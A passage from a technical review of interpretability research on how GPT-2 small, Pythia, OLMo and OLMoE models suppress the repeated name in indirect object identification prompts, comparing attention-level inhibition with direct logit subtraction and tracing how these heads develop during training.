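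The gains from the two kinds of head overlap. They are 31.9 and 28.5 percentage points separately but 44.1 together. If combining the interventions doesn't undo any correction, at least 16% of the prompts can be corrected by intervening on either kind of head alone.

Head 12.3 also lowers logits directly, so the mover heads' attention is better evidence of attention-level inhibition than accuracy is. On the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

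Head 19.1 can't have caused this change in attention, because none of the main mover heads is in a later layer. The change must therefore have started with the three inhibition heads. This is good causal evidence that what these heads attend to affects where the mover heads attend, even when the words are colours rather than names.

The attention figures also suggest that the inhibition heads lower the attention scores of the wrong colours. If they had only raised the score of the right colour, that colour would have gained at least as much attention as the wrong ones lost, because the weights sum to one. It gained much less, so some of the attention must have gone elsewhere. This assumes that both figures are changes in attention weight, averaged over the same heads.

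The experiment doesn't show that the signal goes directly from the inhibition heads to the mover heads' queries, because forcing the attention changed everything downstream and other heads or MLPs could have relayed the signal. The attention measurements also exclude the prompts that the intervention corrected, and the mover heads might have responded differently on those. Path patching from the forced heads to the mover heads' queries on those prompts would test both possibilities.

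## Do other models suppress the repeated name through attention or by subtraction?

In GPT-2 small, the subtracting heads mostly lower the right answer, "Mary". In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, attention-level inhibition and subtraction both seem to suppress "John". Pythia-160M is one of a family of open models trained on the same text, each with 154 saved copies from different stages of training.

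### Both mechanisms in Pythia-160M

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, repeated the path patching experiments on Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found name movers, which copy "Mary", and copy suppression heads, which lower the logit of "John". Both kinds of head affect the logits directly.

They then patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers. A head counted as an S-inhibition head if removing its position signal lowered the logit difference and made the name movers attend less to IO and more to S. Some heads met all three criteria, and the name movers use the signal from these heads, but the copy suppression heads do not. Pythia therefore has heads that act on the name movers' attention and separate heads that act on the logits.

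The classification of copy suppression heads is less secure. Tigges and colleagues used McDougall and colleagues' ablation, which removes everything except copy suppression, and required it to preserve more than 10% of a head's effect. This threshold is low, since many heads in GPT-2 small that mainly do something else would easily pass it. They also kept only heads whose removal lowered the logit difference. A head like 10.7 would fail that test, so the rule favours suppressors that help.

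Sources also disagree about the roles of some individual heads. Merullo and colleagues used path patching on Pythia-160M and found one inhibition head, 6.6, which acts on head 9.5, which they call a mover. As in GPT-2 small, the inhibition head communicates mainly through a single component of its weights. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists 9.5 as lowering the correct name's logit. The connection from 6.6 fits either label, since in GPT-2 small head 8.6 feeds the queries of both name movers and negative name movers. Patching 9.5's direct path to the logits and recording Mary's logit separately would show which label is correct.

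*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* also questions Tigges and colleagues' labeling of head 2.6 as a previous token head. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

### A head that attends to S2 and lowers "John"

The best-studied suppressor in Pythia-160M is head 8.9. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) replaced each head's output in the fully trained model with its average, and found that replacing the output of 8.9 lowered the logit difference the most, from 3.79 to 1.13. They repeated the search in two larger Pythia models.

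| Model | Head | Attention from END to S2 | Direct projection on S | Fall in logit difference when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8.9 | 0.934 | −6.22 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-410M | 12.12 | 0.336 | −2.10 | 1.76 |
| Pythia-1B | 11.0 | 0.527 | −7.27 | 1.59 |

The direct projection is a form of direct logit attribution. Its negative sign means that each head writes in a direction that lowers the logit for "John". Dahiya and Blondin treat the attention and projection figures as descriptive, and only the last column comes from an intervention.

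The projection is a poor guide to how much a head matters. It is largest in Pythia-1B, where replacing the head's output with an average has the smallest effect. One possible reason is that the projection leaves out the head's effect on "Mary". The average may also still lower the logits of names in general, and later heads may compensate, as they do in GPT-2 small.

The replacement experiment changes head 8.9's output on every path, so it doesn't identify the mechanism either. The head could lower the logit of "John" directly, stop heads in layers 9 to 11 from attending to "John", or do both. The projection is good evidence for some direct subtraction, but nobody has measured how much of the 2.66 comes from it.

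Head 8.9 also differs from head 10.7 of GPT-2 small in how it seems to find its target. Tigges and colleagues suggest that Pythia's copy suppression heads lower "John" because earlier layers already predict both names and the heads respond to the one that is repeated most. Head 8.9 puts 0.934 of its attention on S2, which leaves at most 0.066 for all other tokens, including S1. A head that responded only to the predicted word should attend to both mentions of "John", so 8.9 must be using something that distinguishes them, such as a mark of repetition or the position of S2.

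Another experiment supports a role for repetition in head 8.9's attention to S2. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP's output with its output on a prompt without a repeated name, this attention fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Almost none of the effect reached the head directly, so other components must relay the information. Head 8.9 attends to S2 like an S-inhibition head, but its output resembles that of a negative name mover.

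The order of the layers may help explain why the two models suppress different names. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 reads the residual stream after name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have written "Mary" into it. In Pythia-160M, head 8.9 acts before any head in layer 9, including 9.5, when "Mary" may not yet be the stronger prediction. One could test this hypothesis by adding a name mover's output to the stream before layer 8 and checking whether 8.9 shifts towards suppressing "Mary".

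### Copying comes first in training

Copies of the Pythia models saved during training show how a model behaves when it can copy names but can't yet suppress "John". After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-160M ranks "Mary" above "John" on only 31.7% of prompts, with an average logit difference of −0.753. Dahiya and Blondin call this low point the floor. The share of prompts also fell below 50% in nine other training runs that varied the random seed, data order or starting weights.

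At the floor, the model wrongly favors S over IO, giving them average probabilities of 2.4% and 1.2%, but on 98.67% of prompts its top prediction is neither name. Its loss on ordinary text falls throughout this period, so it is getting better at predicting text in general.

Copying heads cause part of the wrong preference. Dahiya and Blondin picked 21 heads in Pythia-160M on one set of prompts and tested them on others. They replaced each head's output at END with its average over prompts without a repeated name, and the logit difference rose by 0.80. Similar experiments raised it by 0.29 in Pythia-410M and 0.38 in Pythia-1B.

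This shows that the heads do harm, but not that they copy. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the value vectors that the heads read at S1 with those of another name. In Pythia-160M, the logit of the original name fell by 2.0 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.3, so the heads copy the name they read there.

The 21 heads include 4.6, which Tigges and colleagues found behaves like a name mover from about 4 billion to 30 billion tokens of training. At Pythia's batch size that is roughly steps 1,900 to 14,300, so the behaviour begins at about the time of the floor. The set also includes 6.6, which Merullo and colleagues identified as an inhibition head in the trained model. Those findings are compatible because the 21 heads as a group later change from harming the task to helping it.

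Meanwhile, head 8.9 does almost nothing at the floor and changes sharply over the next thousand steps.

| Training step | 8.9's attention to S2 | Direct projection on S |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head learns to attend to S2 faster than it learns to subtract. At step 3,000 its attention is at 91% of its final value, while its projection is at 22%. The projection could also have grown because the unembedding vectors changed, so the table alone doesn't show that the head's output-value matrix was slower to develop.

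### Transplanting the suppressor

To test whether head 8.9's training is enough to improve the early model, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's mature weights into that model at its performance floor and changed nothing else. They did the same with the corresponding heads in the larger models.

| Model | Logit difference at the floor | With the mature head | Share of the eventual improvement | Accuracy between the two names |
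|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads at once recovered −4.7%, 10.7% and 5.9% of the improvement, so the effect isn't a general benefit of importing mature weights. The early head also needed more than extra strength, since multiplying its output by 16 at the floor of Pythia-160M only raised the logit difference to −0.535.

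Layer order provides some evidence that the transplanted head 8.9 works by subtraction. Of the 21 copying heads, 14 are in layers 2 to 8. Head 8.9 can't change where these heads attend, because it only affects later layers. It can only counteract their output, directly or through later components. The other seven are in layers 9 to 11, where 8.9 could also reduce their attention to "John".

The third measurement in the earlier signature table would separate these effects. Researchers could transplant head 8.9 into the early model while holding the attention weights of later heads at their original values. If most of the improvement remained, it would come from subtraction or from how later components process the changed residual stream, whereas if it disappeared, it would depend on changes in attention.

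The suppressor alone isn't enough to produce the mature behaviour. In Pythia-410M, adding the mature weights of eight heads that promote the right name raised the share recovered from 67.9% to 88.1%.

### Why suppression might come later

One proposal was that negative heads form to correct naive copying, which would require the copying to exist first. Dahiya and Blondin tested this order in a separately trained 160M model with more frequent checkpoints. A group of copying heads was reliably harmful by step 1,800, and a group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only by step 6,000.

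Tigges and colleagues found less separation, with copy suppression heads appearing on about the same timescale as name movers, though at varying speeds. They scored how much each head behaves like a copy suppression head on ordinary text, while Dahiya and Blondin measured how much the heads help on IOI sentences. A head could learn to suppress copied words before it learns to suppress the right ones in the IOI task.

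The order fits the naive copying proposal, but the hedging explanation predicts a similar one, since a head can't temper a confident prediction before the model makes one. Dahiya and Blondin found that the mix of training data can be enough to produce the temporary failure in a small artificial task. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98% of the sequences, the right answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first, and the right answer was the middle one.

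In all ten runs, accuracy on the sequences with a repeat fell below chance. In nine of them, disrupting the repeated symbol helped the model early in training and hurt it later. A common copying rule with a rare exception can therefore produce the pattern. The experiment doesn't show whether the models learned the exception through attention or by subtraction.

### Two accounts of the same reversal

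*Detection Without Suppression* describes the same temporary failure but attributes the recovery to S-inhibition heads. Both studies replace the residual stream at S2 in Pythia-160M with its value on a prompt that has no repeated name, and they get very similar results.

| | *Detection Without Suppression* | Dahiya and Blondin |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit difference during the dip | +0.94 | +0.953 |
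| Change after recovery | −4.13 | −4.123 |
| Accuracy during the dip | 41% | 31.7% |
| Components credited with the recovery | S-inhibition heads | A suppressing head, 8.9 |

The two papers are probably versions of one project. Both also use nine training runs that vary the seed, the data or the starting weights. Dahiya and Blondin mention an earlier version at an ICML 2026 workshop but cite it under a different title, so the connection is unconfirmed.

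The accounts agree that disrupting S2 helps the early model, in which the second "John" raises the probability of that name, and harms the trained model, which needs S2 to identify the wrong answer. But this experiment can't distinguish attention-level inhibition from subtraction, because S-inhibition heads and head 8.9 both read S2.

They would conflict only if "S-inhibition head" in *Detection Without Suppression* means a head that works through the name movers' queries. If the term covers any head that attends to S2 and reduces the preference for "John", head 8.9 could be an S-inhibition head. The likely explanation for why these heads contribute so much more than the name movers would then change too, because much of their contribution could be direct subtraction rather than an effect on the name movers.

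*Detection Without Suppression* reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could detect the repetition at S2 with 99% accuracy during the dip. A probe on the untrained model already scored about 89%, so most of this accuracy does not depend on the model's training. The later work removed the decoded direction from the model at the floor. The model's accuracy fell from 31.7% to as low as 23.0%, so the information that a name is repeated did not cause the wrong preference.

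### Pythia-1B, OLMo and OLMoE

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks.

Xu picked up to five "S-inhibition" heads in each model by their attention alone. At END, a head had to put at least 0.1 of its attention on a mention of S, and at least twice as much on that mention as on IO. Xu picked "name mover" heads by their attention to IO relative to S. He then replaced each group's outputs with average outputs and compared the effect with that of doing the same to ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

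| Model | Normal accuracy | Change without "S-inhibition" heads | Random heads | Change without "name mover" heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 90.4% | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |

The changes are in percentage points, and accuracy here means that "Mary" outranks every other word, not just "John". For OLMo, Xu also calls the effect of the "S-inhibition" heads infinitely larger than that of random heads, but that comparison uses a single random set, whose removal happened to help. Across ten random sets, the effect is still clearly larger, at 4.8 times that of random heads.

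These heads matter in Pythia-1B and OLMo, but the way Xu chose them doesn't show how they work, because a head that changes the name movers' queries and a head that subtracts "John" from the output can both attend strongly to S. Xu describes the OLMo heads as classical S-inhibition, but then says that they write a signal that reduces the subject's logit. The second description would fit a subtracting head in GPT-2 small. Path patching to the logits and to the name movers' queries would show which kind of head OLMo has.

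Choosing heads by attention can also miss important ones. Head 11.0, whose replacement had the largest effect in Dahiya and Blondin's test of Pythia-1B, isn't among Xu's five for the same model. Dahiya and Blondin measured its attention to S2 at 0.527, higher than the 0.50 of Xu's top head. It may have failed Xu's filter because it also attended to IO, or the different prompts may have changed its attention.

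The "name mover" result in Pythia-1B needs similar caution. Xu concludes that these heads only read an answer that earlier layers have already computed, because accuracy rises when they are removed. But self-repair may be hiding what they contribute, as it does for the name movers in GPT-2 small. Self-repair could also explain why removing both groups together lowered accuracy by 53 points, twice the 26 expected from adding the separate changes, and took the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47.

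### A sign of subtraction in OLMoE

In OLMoE, removing the "S-inhibition" heads lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 but hardly changed how often "Mary" was the top prediction. Xu interprets this as one mechanism choosing the top prediction and another setting its margin over "John". A simpler possibility is that the heads subtract from the logit for "John".

Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 10, "John" 6 and "the" 9.8. If removing a subtracting head raises "John" by 3, "Mary" is still the top prediction. If removing an S-inhibition head narrows the gap between the names by the same amount, but does so by raising "John" by 1.8 and lowering "Mary" by 1.2, "the" overtakes "Mary". OLMoE ranks some word other than the two names first on about 41% of prompts, so "Mary" often has close competitors. A general fall in the logit of "Mary" should therefore have reduced accuracy.

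The order of the layers also suggests subtraction. Three of the five heads, 13.1, 13.2 and 13.5, come after all five of OLMoE's best "name mover" candidates, so they can't change where the candidates attend. But the other two come early enough to affect at least some of the candidates. Averages could also hide gains on some prompts and losses on others, and removing the heads might have lowered the logits of words like "the" as well. Measuring the logits for "Mary", "John" and the competing words separately would settle this with less work than a full path analysis.

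Xu reports that GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" above "John" on only 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues had earlier found 99.3%. A gap that large suggests a difference in the test rather than in the model. The three larger models scored at least 99.6% on the same comparison, so whatever caused the gap doesn't seem to have affected them.

### Other training runs and other tasks

Dahiya and Blondin also studied two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained separately from OpenAI's. Replacing the most important head in each trained model lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one and 1.51 in the other. At training step 1,500, the same heads had almost no effect.

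These heads, 10.10 in one model and 10.7 in the other, are in the second-to-last layer, so they could change attention only in layer 11. Direct effects on the logits are therefore likely. But those effects needn't be subtractions, because the search picked whichever head helped most, which could have been one that copies "Mary". Head 10.7 shares its number with the negative name mover in OpenAI's model only by coincidence.

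A suppressing head also appears in a factual recall task, where the repeated word points to the right answer. Each prompt gives the capital of one country, then the capital of another, and then names the first country again. The model has to give that country's capital instead of the most recent one. Its accuracy fell to 8.3% at step 3,000 and recovered to 91.7% by the end of training.

Dahiya and Blondin found a head in the trained model that helps suppress the wrong capital. Replacing it reduced the right answer's lead from 1.97 to 0.64. At step 3,000, replacing it changed the lead by only 0.04. Each capital has appeared once, so the head can't find the wrong answer by looking for a repeated name. The experiment measures the head's total effect, so, as with 8.9, some of that effect could come from changes in the attention of later heads.
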